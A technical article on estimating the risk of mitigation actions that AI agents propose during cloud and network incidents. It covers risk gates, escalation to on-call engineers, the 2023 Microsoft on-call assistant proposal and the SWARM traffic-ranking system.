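# Risk assessment of AI-proposed actions in live production systems

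## Live faults, mitigations and the check before an action runs

When a live cloud service or computer network fails, such as when a router drops packets or a new software release slows everything down, somebody has to change the running system to stop the damage. They usually have to do it in a hurry, and often before anyone knows what went wrong. Companies and researchers now build AI agents for this work, in which a large language model reads logs, queries monitoring tools, and proposes or runs a command. A command that can end an outage can also worsen it or start another. Risk assessment of AI-proposed actions means estimating how much harm a command may do before it runs, then using that estimate to decide whether to run it, look for another or call a person.

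### From alarm to repair

Engineers call the running system that serves customers "production" and an unplanned failure in it an "incident". *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of incident reports from five cloud platforms, describes four stages in handling an incident. In detection, a monitoring program or a customer notices that something is wrong. In triage, engineers judge how serious it is and assign it to a team. In diagnosis, that team looks for the cause, and in mitigation it acts to restore the service. Strictly, a mitigation is an action that stops or reduces the harm of a fault before anyone repairs the cause. The repair, such as a corrected line of code, can wait until the fault is no longer harming users.

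The stages overlap, and mitigation often comes before the diagnosis is complete. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, argued from experience at Google that a team should judge itself by how fast it mitigates, because nobody has found an easy way to understand problems faster. It is easier to prepare a few actions that help against many different problems. Some vendor figures fit this argument. Snowflake's *Troubleshoot Incidents Faster by Giving Your AI SRE Unified Telemetry* (2026) reports that a complex incident among its customers takes 10 minutes to detect, 120 to investigate and 15 to remediate. The investigation figure may be overstated, since Snowflake sells products meant to shorten that stage.

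Engineers handling severe incidents at Microsoft showed the same preference for quick relief. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* that code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, yet engineers ended only 7.6% by changing the code. Another 19.7% went away without intervention, for instance because the service retried failed requests until they succeeded, so the best action is sometimes to do nothing.

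The on-call engineer, who is responsible for handling faults when they occur, makes the decision. At Microsoft, incidents in the two highest severity classes go to that engineer immediately, according to *FixItFlow* (2026), a study of troubleshooting guides. For incidents that involve many people, Google's *Incident Response* recommends a clear line of command with roles that the team has agreed on beforehand. An agent that proposes a restart in the middle of the night therefore needs a decision from a particular person, who may be asleep.

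That delay is expensive. Tran and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour of downtime during peak sales costs Amazon up to $100 million. Incident response is usually measured by time to mitigation, which runs from the report of a fault until it stops affecting users. This measure gives everyone involved a reason to act early, even on alarms that turn out to be false. A mitigation run on a false alarm has no benefit but still carries its full risk. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the incidents that monitoring programs raised in Microsoft's generative-AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in its other services.

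### What a mitigation can break

Almost all large services use the same few mitigations. In a walkthrough of a simulated outage, Google Cloud treats them as a fixed set from which a language model can choose: drain traffic, roll back, restart or add capacity. The table adds load shedding and gives one way each action can do harm.

| Mitigation | What it does | One way it does harm |
|---|---|---|
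| Restart | Stops a process or machine and starts it again | Data and unfinished work that existed only in memory disappear |
| Rollback | Returns software or settings to an earlier version | The earlier version cannot read data that the newer one wrote |
| Traffic shift (drain, failover) | Sends requests to another machine, site or network path | The receiving path overloads and fails as well |
| Adding capacity | Starts more copies of a service | The new copies open more connections than a shared database can hold |
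| Load shedding | Rejects some requests so that the rest get through | Rejected clients try again at once and the load rises |

An action's risk depends on when it runs. Google's *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running) gives the example of draining a cell, or taking one unit of a service out of the pool that receives traffic. This carries little risk on an ordinary day, but when traffic peaks in a region, the remaining cells may not have room for the extra requests. Google therefore assesses each action an agent proposes against current conditions, such as other deployments in progress and the time of day.

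An action's risk also depends on the component it changes. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents for network and IT operations, point out that moving traffic between front-end servers that store no data is generally low-risk. Changing which copy of a database is the primary, by contrast, can disturb the order of writes or lose some of them.

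*Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a fifteen-minute global YouTube outage in 2016 caused by a bug in a caching system. Engineers tried a risky load-shedding procedure, which fixed nothing and set off a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part brings down the next. Walcer and colleagues conclude that the riskiness of a mitigation should scale with the severity of the outage. They also recommend automating mitigations, a lesson they draw from a network failure in 2023 that lasted six days. These two recommendations conflict unless something judges the risk of each automated action before it runs.

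Standard actions also make up a smaller share of mitigations than the closed set suggests. Rollbacks, scaling, restarts and traffic failovers account for about 27% of the mitigations in the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified. Engineers improvised in 22.4% of cases, and in 54.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services. One improvised fix combined blocking a malicious user with a new limit on request size. A check designed only for restarts and rollbacks would be of little use in assessing a proposal like that.

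### Terms for the check

In a running example from Bilal and colleagues, a service becomes slow after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries and proposes switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. A *wrapper*, which is a program outside the AI model, receives each proposed action and decides whether it may run in production.

The *risk assessor* supplies the estimate of harm that the wrapper needs. An internal assessor is the proposing model's own reasoning. An external one is a separate model, program or person, and a 2023 Microsoft proposal called for using both. Many estimates use *blast radius*, which is how much of the system an action could harm. Each method that uses the term computes it differently; Bilal and colleagues suggest counting what the action affects and setting a limit on the count. *Reversibility* is how reliably and quickly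 an operator can undo the action. Switching a feature off is usually easy to reverse, but deleting the only copy of a file cannot be undone.

If the wrapper refuses an action, it can pass the decision to a human engineer (*escalation*). It can also start a *safe-action search*, which generates and compares alternatives to find one with lower risk that still deals with the fault. When an action fails its check, Bilal and colleagues' procedure rejects it, proposes safer ones and sends the engineer the evidence so far.

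A wrapper can mistakenly allow a harmful action (a *false pass*) or stop or escalate a harmless one (a *false block*). Counting these mistakes requires knowing what each action would have done, which is hard in production because a blocked action never runs. Researchers therefore use *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing a known fault in a test system to see how a method responds. AIOpsLab, one of the benchmarks in the survey, sets up a cloud environment, injects faults and lets an agent work on them through a command line.

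### Impact plus weighted risk, behind a gate

The survey also states the choice in general form:

a\* = the action *a* in M that minimises Impact(*a*) + λ · Risk(*a*), subject to g(*a*, E, Π) = 1

M is the set of permitted mitigations. Each organisation divides it into low-risk actions with well-tested rollbacks and high-risk ones, such as a change to a database's structure. Bilal and colleagues want that division written into enforced policy rather than the model's prompt. Impact can be read as the harm to users under the chosen action, and Risk as the further damage the action might do. The weight λ (lambda) sets how many units of impact equal one unit of risk. The gate g takes the action, the evidence E and the policy Π as inputs and returns yes or no, and a no rules out the action regardless of its score.

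Bilal and colleagues call this formula a proposed template and leave each benchmark to define and calibrate the two terms and λ. For changes to network configuration, they do break risk down into a weighted sum of blast radius, the change's distance from patterns known to be safe, and the share of the affected configuration that tests do not exercise. An operator could compute that score quickly, but it contains no probability of harm and shares no unit with minutes of outage, so the conversion between them depends entirely on λ.

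Even a gate that works perfectly guarantees only the properties its designers modelled, as Bilal and colleagues note. A gate can also fail when its evidence is out of date. A *stale check* is one whose result no longer holds when the action runs. This can happen in an outage because the system can change between the check and the command.

The formula omits the option of escalating to a person, because M contains only mitigations. In the survey's procedure, the agent escalates when a check fails, a budget runs out or another stopping rule applies, but the formula doesn't include the harm from waiting for a person. Adding this harm is easy and shows how much the choice depends on the risk estimate.

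### A worked decision

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an outage causes 1 unit of loss per minute. The system pages an engineer when the outage starts. The engineer takes 12 minutes to arrive and any fix takes 2 minutes, so escalating results in a loss of 14 units. The agent could try a mitigation while the engineer is on the way. If it works, the outage ends after 2 minutes. If it has no effect, the engineer fixes the fault as before and the loss is still 14 units. If it does harm, the loss is 122 units, with 2 from the minutes the mitigation takes and 120 from everything after that until full recovery.

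| | Cost | Lower harm estimate | Higher harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action works | 2 | 80% | 75% |
| No effect | 14 | 15% | 15% |
| Harm | 122 | 5% | 10% |
| Expected cost of acting | | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| Cost of escalating | | 14 | 14 |

The agent should act if the chance of harm is 5% but wait if it is 10%. The threshold is 8.5%, assuming the chance of no effect stays at 15%. Few operators could estimate the risk of a real action precisely enough to know which side of the threshold it falls on. Suppose a team has run a particular restart 100 times in comparable conditions, which is more data than most teams would have, and it did harm 5 times. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%, a range that extends well to either side of the threshold.

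The survey's λ behaves in the same way. In the lower estimate, 6 of the 9.8 units are the expected extra damage (5% of 120) and 3.8 are everything else. Any λ above 1.7 makes escalation the better choice, even though the outage itself is unchanged. The engineer's distance also matters. If she is 30 minutes away, acting stays the better choice until the chance of harm reaches about 21%. A fixed rule such as "block anything above 10% risk" would be too lax when she is 12 minutes away and too strict when she is 30 minutes away.

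### What a good check lets through

A check also has to work over many proposals, most of them harmless. If 50 out of 1,000 proposals would do harm, a check that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest will stop 45 harmful actions and let 5 through. It will also block 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so 95 of its 140 blocks will be mistakes.

Two in three escalations turn out to be needless, which gives engineers good reason to start approving them unread. The check still lowers the average cost. Using the prices from the worked decision, with its 5% chance of harm, running every proposal costs 9.8 on average and escalating every one costs 14. The check reduces the average to 5.9, because each harmful action it catches saves 108 and each false block wastes only about 10. If it stopped half of the harmless proposals, almost all of that gain would be lost, even with the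 same 90% catch rate.

This arithmetic assumes that the check takes no time and that an engineer who receives an escalation always chooses correctly. Both assumptions make the check look better than it is. For example, a five-minute check turns a two-minute fix into a seven-minute one. The catch rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a check.

### How far agents now act on their own

Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to late August 2026 and found 13 published systems in which a language model does operational work. Eight of them only read and analyse. The other five can propose changes or make them within limits, and four of those five carried changes out, mostly in test environments. None of the 13 studies evaluated the full chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Companies do not publish everything they run, so more such systems may well be in use.

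Company reports are similar, with exceptions. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent at Amazon's Kiro team that diagnosed a night-time alarm in under 14 minutes. The engineer read its brief and decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE*, a different post from the one on draining cells, reports agents that mitigate incidents autonomously "in some cases" but gives no percentage. Google's rule is to require human approval at first and widen agents' authority in steps. A co-founder of the vendor Komodor makes the boldest claim, in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, that its agent solves about 30% of cases alone and informs a human afterwards. Commercial agents differ in what they may do without approval.

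The ways agents fail give some support for this restraint. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave four prototype agents small jobs on virtual machines. The agents completed between one third and two thirds of the updates. Three of them failed a job that required destroying and rebuilding a machine, at the step of saving the old one. The prototypes ran on GPT-4-era models, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. In a more recent conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but finds that they still confuse correlation with cause. This confusion can lead an agent to restart the wrong service even when it has read every log correctly.

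## The 2023 Microsoft proposal for an on-call assistant that heeds risk estimates

In 2023 a group from Microsoft and MIT proposed an AI assistant that would receive risk estimates for its own suggestions and use them to look for safer ones. Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues presented the design in *A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management* at HotNets, a workshop for early ideas in networking. They had interviewed on-call engineers with at least five years of experience at a large cloud provider and analysed real incidents from several teams. They also replayed old incidents to see how hypothetical assistant designs would have fitted into the engineers' work. They did not build the assistant, so they could not measure how well it works.

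In a September 2023 preprint, Hamadanian and colleagues concluded that an on-call assistant has to be iterative, safe and adaptive. It should test explanations step by step, cause no extra harm, and keep up as teams change the network. They compared two earlier language-model assistants with these requirements and rated neither as reliable and safe.

### From explanation to action

One example in the proposal is an outage at Google, which at the time ran two long-distance networks called B2 and B4. During an upgrade, a brief configuration inconsistency led the traffic controller to treat B4 as failed. The controller moved all of B4's traffic to B2, which overloaded and dropped packets. A program with data only on the packet loss would suggest a broken switch or a burst of traffic as the cause. An engineer would check both possibilities, notice that B4 was carrying no traffic and work backwards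 from there.

The design copies this way of working with three modules, each run by a language model. Suppose a network link is dropping packets. The *hypothesis former* lists possible explanations, such as a faulty link, an overloaded link or broken monitoring, with a confidence score and a reason for each. The engineer picks which explanations to test. The *hypothesis tester* then identifies tools that could test them. It might query the link's utilisation (the share of its capacity in use) or tell the engineer to ask a customer for a record of the lost packets. The engineer verifies both the test and the interpretation of its result, and the process repeats until the tests support an explanation.

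The *mitigation planner* takes the tested explanation and lists possible actions with the risk of each. In a sketch of the planner's screen, the options include isolating part of the network and escalating to a specialist team. The engineer chooses an action, runs it with the usual tools and gives the results to the planner, which judges whether the action worked. That judgement needs evidence from the service itself. In their survey of AI in running online services, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn that a command can report success while the service stays broken.

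### Why only the engineer may start a mitigation

Hamadanian and colleagues allow only the engineer to start a mitigation, for two reasons. First, a mitigation can seriously harm the cloud's customers, and a person should be responsible if it is started too early. Second, the hypotheses and tests are meant to reduce the engineer's uncertainty, and the assistant's own uncertainty is hard to assess. Better confidence estimates from the model would weaken the second reason but not the first, which does not depend on how good the model is.

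They also claim that the rule adds protection without delaying mitigation. This is plausible when the engineer is already at work and has approved each hypothesis, because reading one more list takes little time. It is less plausible for an agent that could act before anyone has answered the page. An engineer who takes 12 minutes to arrive has used 40% of the 30 minutes within which cloud providers try to mitigate an incident.

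Engineers may approve some high-confidence, low-risk suggestions in advance. The design sets no thresholds for confidence or risk, and it is unclear whether advance approval could ever cover a mitigation. If it could, the system would use the risk estimate to select which mitigations to run, without an engineer checking the estimate for errors first.

### Two assessors and a search for lower risk

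The interviews gave a practical reason to plan for risk from the start. If an assistant might do serious harm and cannot reliably warn engineers when that is likely, they will bypass it. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore want both an internal and an external assessment of every mitigation.

The internal risk assessment comes from the language model and describes in words what could go wrong. In the proposal's example, engineers have isolated a link, or taken it out of use. If the link is still faulty, putting it back may increase packet loss. The external assessment is a number from a white-box algorithm, which calculates from known principles of networking in steps that an engineer can inspect. It might give a 23% risk that restoring link A disrupts a microservice, one of the small programs that make up a large service. The 23% is only an illustration and was not calculated.

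Hamadanian and colleagues consider both language models and risk-estimating algorithms necessary. An algorithm can estimate how likely a danger is, but only if its designers included that danger. A language model can identify other dangers but may estimate their likelihood poorly.

A second assessor adds little if it shares the proposer's mistakes. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) describes a "risk assessor" agent that is another prompt to the same small model that plans the repair. The second prompt may reveal a danger that the model left out the first time. But if the model is wrong about the network, both answers will probably contain the error, so this assessor is closer to internal than external.

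The design also puts a wrapper around the assistant to analyse each proposed mitigation statistically. According to the preprint, the wrapper should analyse the mitigation's outcome and its effect on the network, as SWARM does when it predicts how a network mitigation will affect customers' traffic. The planner then uses the feedback from all the assessors to search for actions with lower risk.

To guide that search, the external assessor has to estimate the size of the harm as well as its probability. In the worked decision from the previous section, an action that works leads to a loss of 2 units, while waiting for the engineer or taking an action that has no effect leads to a loss of 14. If the chance of harm is 23% and the chance of no effect stays at 15%, the action works 62% of the time. Acting is then worthwhile only if the total loss from a harmful outcome is less than about 46 units,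 or 46 minutes of the current outage. The loss may be far smaller than that if a microservice fails for five minutes, or far larger if a database is lost.

The proposal also does not specify how the planner should weigh an action's benefit against its risk, or when it should stop searching. The planner has to consider benefit because doing nothing often carries the least risk of side effects. It needs a stopping rule because a long search tends to find actions whose risk the assessor underestimates. For example, if an assessor wrongly passes one in ten harmful actions and its errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that it will pass at least one of ten different harmful actions.

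The planner has to detect when no action on the list is acceptable. In *SoK*, a review of AI decisions in network control, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a decision engine on this in two tasks. The engine requested a new option in 45 of 48 cases that lacked a suitable one, but it escalated only 4 of 120 routes that were impossible to provide. Success on one task did not predict success on the other, which is a good reason to leave this check to a program outside the model.

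### Three gaps in the existing risk tools

Engineers already had analytical tools for estimating the risk of a network change. Hamadanian and colleagues found three shortcomings in these tools, and their criticism included SWARM, even though it was their example for the wrapper.

The tools measure a proxy instead of the harm to applications. For example, suppose two links can each carry 100 gigabits per second. Link A carries 40 and is dropping packets, while link B carries 45. If an engineer isolates A and sends its traffic over B, utilisation on B rises from 45% to 85%, which seems to leave room to spare. The engineer needs to know how this will affect the applications that used A, but the tool gives the same number whatever those applications are. Overnight backups would probably be unaffected. With a payment service, short bursts could fill the queues on B and make payments time out,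 even though average utilisation stays at 85%.

The tools also cover few mitigations. They can assess isolating a faulty link, but not moving the affected virtual machines elsewhere, rerouting only part of the traffic, or any mitigation that engineers improvise. This restricts the search for a safer action, because if the safest option has no risk estimate, the planner must either leave it out or rely on the model's own estimate.

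Finally, none of the tools accounts for the risk that a mitigation will cause a new incident. Hamadanian and colleagues mention a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. Their Google case is a larger example, in which an automatic response to a failure that had not happened shifted traffic and overloaded B2. They use the case only to argue for step-by-step diagnosis.

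An outage at Amazon's cloud service in Tokyo suggests how hard this is to predict. Several network devices stopped forwarding traffic, so engineers removed them, and the same failure appeared on other devices. A new protocol, introduced months earlier, had a defect that one customer's traffic happened to trigger. A tool that checked only whether the remaining devices had enough capacity could have approved every removal. Past incidents would not have helped either, because the protocol was new.

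### A causal graph with numbers on it

Hamadanian and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of assessor to overcome these limits. Given a mitigation, the language model identifies what is at risk and draws a causal graph whose arrows show where trouble in one component can cause trouble in another. Analytical tools then calculate the risks along the arrows.

Invented numbers can illustrate the proposal's own example, in which the graph runs from link A to the microservice. Suppose repair records give a 46% chance that the link is still faulty, and a traffic model gives a 50% chance that a faulty link disrupts the microservice. Multiplying the two gives a 23% chance that the link disrupts the microservice. This is better than a utilisation figure because it estimates the risk to something customers use. The model could also draw a graph for an improvised mitigation that no existing tool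 covers, though someone would still have to find numbers for its arrows.

The proposal's weak point is that it in effect assigns zero risk to any component missing from the graph. Suppose link A also carries the copies that a database sends to its backup site, and the model leaves the database out of the graph. A faulty link would interrupt the copying 40% of the time, independently of what happens to the microservice. The true chance of some disruption is then 32%, but the engineer still sees 23%. The analytical tools cannot correct this because they calculate only what the graph contains, and their result does not indicate that anything is missing.

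Merging the assessors also removes some of the protection that two separate ones would give. A separate algorithm might flag a danger that the model has missed, but it can't if the model determines what the algorithm examines.

Part of the graph could come from records instead of the model. Many services keep traces, which record how individual requests move between components and so show which components depend on each other. These records have gaps too, since most systems trace only a sample of requests. Zhao and colleagues recommend explicitly marking missing observations in diagnosis, and the same practice would help here. An assessor could list every component it has identified but cannot score, and the wrapper could escalate when the list includes something important. A component missing from both the records and the graph would still be overlooked.

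### Scoring an action that nobody took

Researchers often judged earlier assistants by how closely their answers matched the correct ones. Hamadanian and colleagues want to track time to mitigation and the damage from the assistant's mistakes, including any new incidents its mitigations cause, though both are hard to measure.

Replaying old incidents is the easy way to test the assistant. Stored logs and measurements are enough to answer its queries as long as it only reads data, but they don't show the effects of actions the engineers didn't take. Suppose the engineers rerouted traffic at 02:10, and the assistant would have restarted a router instead. The records only show the network after the rerouting, so a replay cannot show whether the restart would have ended the outage or made it worse.

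One partial answer is to report the time saved when the assistant picks the same mitigation as the engineers, along with how often it picks a different one. This leaves out the cases that matter most for safety, because a harmful action that the engineers avoided never counts as a match. Hamadanian and colleagues suggest estimating the missing outcomes from other incidents in which engineers did use the proposed mitigation. They accept that the estimate would be approximate, since incidents differ. It would probably also be too favourable, because engineers restart a router when they have reason to think a restart will help, so the records mostly come from well-chosen restarts.

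Replay is a smaller problem for testing diagnosis than for testing changes. *FLASH*, by Zhang, Mittal and colleagues, describes a Microsoft agent that diagnoses recurring incidents. According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhang's team evaluated it on 250 production incidents, using prepared outputs in place of live tools. A prepared output can replace the result of a query, since queries leave the network unchanged, but it cannot show how the network would respond to a change.

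An A/B test avoids the problem by randomly assigning each new incident to engineers with or without the assistant. Hamadanian and colleagues call this the most robust evaluation available, but also costly and invasive. Incidents and engineers vary enormously, so a test has to run for a long time, and even longer to detect rare harm. If mitigations caused a new incident in 2.5% of cases without the assistant and 5% with it, a standard test would need about 900 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 suitable incidents a week, this would take 90 weeks, and by then the network and the language model would both have changed. During the test, the assistant's mistakes could also harm customers.

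Production tests are more practical for a narrow set of actions. Zhao and colleagues point to Narya, an older system that doesn't use a language model. It predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines. Its developers were able to run nine experiments in production and measure outcomes over fifteen months because Narya chooses from a small set of actions. An assistant that covered the full range of mitigations would have much less data on each one, so the broad coverage that Hamadanian and colleagues want would make it harder to do the testing they also want.

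### What researchers have built since

Later systems cover parts of the design, such as diagnosis. In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied agents that look for the cause of an incident. Rodrigo Fonseca worked on both this paper and the 2023 proposal.

Fonseca was also a co-author of *LLexus*, a 2024 paper on an agent that carries out troubleshooting guides, the written instructions engineers follow for known problems. The 2023 group had considered this idea but rejected it for well-structured incidents, where a Python script could do the same job. An agent would have required them to connect the model to monitoring tools, limit the damage from its errors and make it follow each guide exactly. An agent makes more sense for the guides that *LLexus* deals with, which are often long, uneven in quality and dependent on unwritten knowledge.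 A human is still responsible for every change the *LLexus* agent suggests.

*Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that goes further towards automatic action. It draws on troubleshooting guides and past mitigations. According to Zhao and colleagues, it runs the actions that its tools support and leaves the rest to the engineer. The paper reports that the assistant significantly shortened time to mitigation in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. This suggests that it saves time, but five incidents are far too few to measure how often it would do harm.

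Other researchers have also looked for ways to choose better actions. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), for instance, describes a planner that simulates outcomes before it chooses. But few systems can yet act on a service. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only give advice and 6 investigate without changing anything. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, can carry out mitigations within set limits, but no controlled comparison in production has measured how often either helps or does harm.

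## SWARM: predicting how a network mitigation will affect customers' traffic

Hamadanian and colleagues gave SWARM as an example of the analysis their wrapper should do. Given a fault in a data-centre network and a list of possible mitigations, SWARM estimates how well customers' traffic would flow under each mitigation and ranks them. Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues (2025) presented it at NSDI, a networked systems conference, in *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking*. They argue that existing systems rely on simple local criteria or proxy measures, and that directly estimating the effect on traffic leads to better choices.

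SWARM's prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python that simulate traffic statistically, without a language model. The calculation is the same whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent proposed the mitigation. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Microsoft first described SWARM in *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023). A later version reports different figures, and the ones given here are from 2023.

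Namyar and colleagues note that some network faults take hours or days to repair because they need a reboot, a reinstalled system or a technician. A mitigation affects customers until the repair is done, so a poor choice does them more harm than it would in a ten-minute outage.

### A link that loses one packet in 100,000

A data-centre network has several layers of switches. Each rack of servers has a switch at the top, which connects to several switches in the layer above, and those connect to several more in the core. This gives servers in different racks many paths between them. In Namyar and colleagues' example, a link between layers starts to corrupt about one packet in 100,000. The receiving switch discards the damaged packets, and the sender has to resend them. The cloud provider whose incidents the researchers studied treats any loss above roughly one packet in a million as an incident,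 so someone has to decide how to respond to the faulty link.

Leaving the link alone gives the slowest transfers higher throughput than the obvious fix, which is to disable the link and let traffic take the other paths. The researchers measure the throughput of each *flow*, a single transfer of data between two servers, and focus on the 1st percentile, the rate that 99% of flows exceed. This rate is 14.2 megabits per second if engineers leave the link alone and 3.6 if they disable it.

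Losing one packet in 100,000 hardly slows a flow down. For a common family of sending protocols, the highest rate a flow can sustain is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate, so a flow that loses one packet in 100,000 can go about 32 times as fast as one that loses one in 100. Disabling the link removes all its capacity and forces its traffic onto the neighbouring links, which affects the slowest flows most.

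Now suppose engineers have disabled the link anyway, and a second link is then cut. The remaining links have to carry the traffic of both. Switching the lossy link back on is now the best option because its capacity matters more than before, even though it is just as faulty.

The researchers compared SWARM with three existing ways of making this decision. The first is the provider's own playbook, which its automatic mitigation system also follows. The second is CorrOpt, a 2017 system that deals only with links that corrupt packets. The third and oldest is from *NetPilot*, in which Wu, Turner and colleagues set out to automate mitigation because data centres built from many cheap switches have more failures. The table gives the three rules as SWARM's developers describe them.

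| Method | What it calculates | Why it misjudges the lossy link |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook | Share of the switch's uplinks that would remain | Ignores how much traffic those uplinks carry |
| CorrOpt | Share of paths to the top layer that would remain | Ignores traffic too, though it looks further than one switch |
| NetPilot | Highest utilisation of any link afterwards | Has no utilisation model for faulty links, so it always disables them |

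A rule that only counts links ignores how much traffic they carry. In a hypothetical example, a switch has four uplinks, and the rule allows engineers to disable one as long as at least half remain. Three would remain, so the rule allows it at any hour. But if each uplink is 80% full at peak time, the traffic would need 107% of the remaining three uplinks' capacity. At night, with each uplink 20% full, it would need only 27%.

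NetPilot does consider load, but maximum utilisation is a poor measure of how well flows perform. It covers only the busiest link in the network and leaves out how many flows cross that link and how much they lose elsewhere. NetPilot also assumes that the rest of the network is lightly used, which is a bad assumption after engineers have disabled several links.

These rules also leave options out. They decide whether to disable the link that has just failed, and they cannot easily evaluate re-enabling a link that was disabled after an earlier fault, because they estimate effects on an otherwise healthy network. SWARM includes doing nothing and undoing an earlier mitigation among the actions it compares. If it had left these out, the best action in each half of the example would have been unavailable, however accurate the estimates were.

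### Simulating traffic that has not arrived yet

SWARM needs the layout of the network, the location, type and severity of the fault, statistics on past traffic, the candidate mitigations, and the operator's rule for comparing results. It stores the network as a graph in which every link has a capacity and a drop rate, from 0% for a healthy link to 100% for one that is down. It therefore needs only the rate at which a link loses packets, not the cause. SWARM models a mitigation by changing the graph or the traffic. For example, disabling a link sets its drop rate to 100%, while moving a virtual machine changes the server where the machine's traffic starts or ends.

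Nobody knows exactly which transfers will start in the next few minutes, so SWARM draws K random *traffic demands* from statistics on how often transfers start, how large they are and which servers exchange data. A demand is a list of transfers, each with a source, destination, size and starting time.

The path of each transfer is uncertain too, because switches spread traffic over several links. For every demand, SWARM draws N random routings, using probabilities from the switches' routing tables. If one switch sends half its traffic over a certain uplink, and the next sends a quarter to a certain core switch, a transfer takes that path with probability one eighth.

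A result from statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, determines how many samples are enough. With *n* independent samples, the observed distribution differs from the true one by at most ε at every point, with probability at least 1 − α, where

ε = √( ln(2/α) / 2*n* )

In tests, the researchers used 32 traffic demands with 1,000 routings each, or 32,000 simulated outcomes per mitigation. At 95% confidence, ε is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 24 points for 32. These are worst-case bounds, and every demand contains many flows, so the estimates are probably more accurate. Still, 32 demands can easily miss rare events. If a harmful burst of traffic occurs in 2% of periods, there is a 52% chance that none of the 32 contains one.

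### Long transfers and short ones

SWARM models long and short flows separately because the factors that limit a transfer depend on its size. In the tests, flows of up to 150 kilobytes counted as short.

Packet loss and link capacity can each limit the speed of a long flow. Most protocols slow down when packets are lost, but the equations that describe this each fit only one protocol, so the researchers measured the effect. They sent long flows across a small test network with ample capacity, varied the loss rate and the delay, and recorded the distribution of speeds. SWARM samples from those measurements to set a maximum speed for each flow. It then accounts for capacity by dividing each link among its flows using *max-min fairness*, which gives every flow an equal share, except that flows unable to use their full share leave the remainder to be split among the others.

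Suppose four flows share a link of 10 gigabits per second, so an equal share is 2.5 each. One of the flows also crosses a faulty link that loses one packet in 100, and measurements show that this loss limits the flow to 1 gigabit per second. That flow gets 1, and the other three get 3 each. If the faulty link lost only one packet in 100,000, the limit would be far above 2.5 and all four flows would get 2.5, as if the link were healthy. SWARM represents the limit as an extra, imaginary link on the flow's path, so that the ordinary fair-sharing algorithm can handle loss and congestion together.

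A flow's share of a link changes as other flows start and finish. SWARM therefore divides time into 200-millisecond steps called epochs. At each step it adds the flows that have just started, recalculates every share, records how much data each flow has sent and removes those that have finished. Take a transfer of 2 gigabits that shares the 10-gigabit link equally with three others. If two of the others finish after 0.4 seconds, its share rises from 2.5 to 5 gigabits per second, and it finishes 0.6 seconds after it started. A single calculation at the start would have predicted 0.8 seconds. When the researchers tried SWARM with only one epoch, its throughput estimates were off by more than 50% on average.

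Short flows finish before such changes matter. Their completion time is the number of round trips they need multiplied by the time each takes, including travel and queueing. The researchers also measured the number of round trips and the queueing delays in a test network, for various flow sizes, loss rates and loads. In an invented example, a request needs four round trips, each with 0.2 milliseconds of travel and 0.1 milliseconds of queueing, so it finishes in 1.2 milliseconds. On a congested path with 0.8 milliseconds of queueing per round trip, it takes 4 milliseconds.

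Leaving queueing delay out of SWARM's model can change which mitigation it selects. In one test, engineers had disabled a link with heavy packet loss, and then the switch's other link began to lose packets. Disabling that one too would have split the network in two. Re-enabling the first link was the best option because it shortened the queues. A version of SWARM without queueing delay rated this the same as doing nothing, and the option it selected made the slowest short transfers take 48% longer than necessary.

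### From samples to a ranking

For each combination of demand and routing, SWARM estimates a set of throughputs and completion times, which it can summarize with a statistic such as the 1st-percentile throughput. The summaries from all the combinations form a *composite distribution* for each mitigation. The wider this distribution, the less certain the estimate. If the 1st-percentile throughput ranged from 12 to 16 megabits per second with the link left alone, and from 3 to 4 with it disabled, leaving it alone would be better almost regardless of which traffic arrived. If the ranges were 2 to 20 and 3 to 18, the better choice would depend almost entirely on the traffic.

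The spread reflects only the uncertainty that SWARM samples. If someone enters the wrong link as the faulty one, every sample contains that mistake, and the distribution can be narrow but wrong. A narrow spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probability of harm is low.

The operator's rule then turns the distributions into a ranking. Most of the tests used one of two rules. The first puts the 99th-percentile completion time of short flows first, which suits services that answer many small requests. If two mitigations are within 10% of each other, the higher 1st-percentile throughput decides, and after that the higher average throughput. The second rule starts with average throughput, which suits bulk transfers, and uses the other two measures to break ties. An operator can also combine all three in a weighted score, where *h* marks the value in a healthy network and lower is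 better:

score = w₀ · (FCT₉₉ / FCT₉₉,ₕ) + w₁ · (T₁,ₕ / T₁) + w₂ · (T_avg,ₕ / T_avg)

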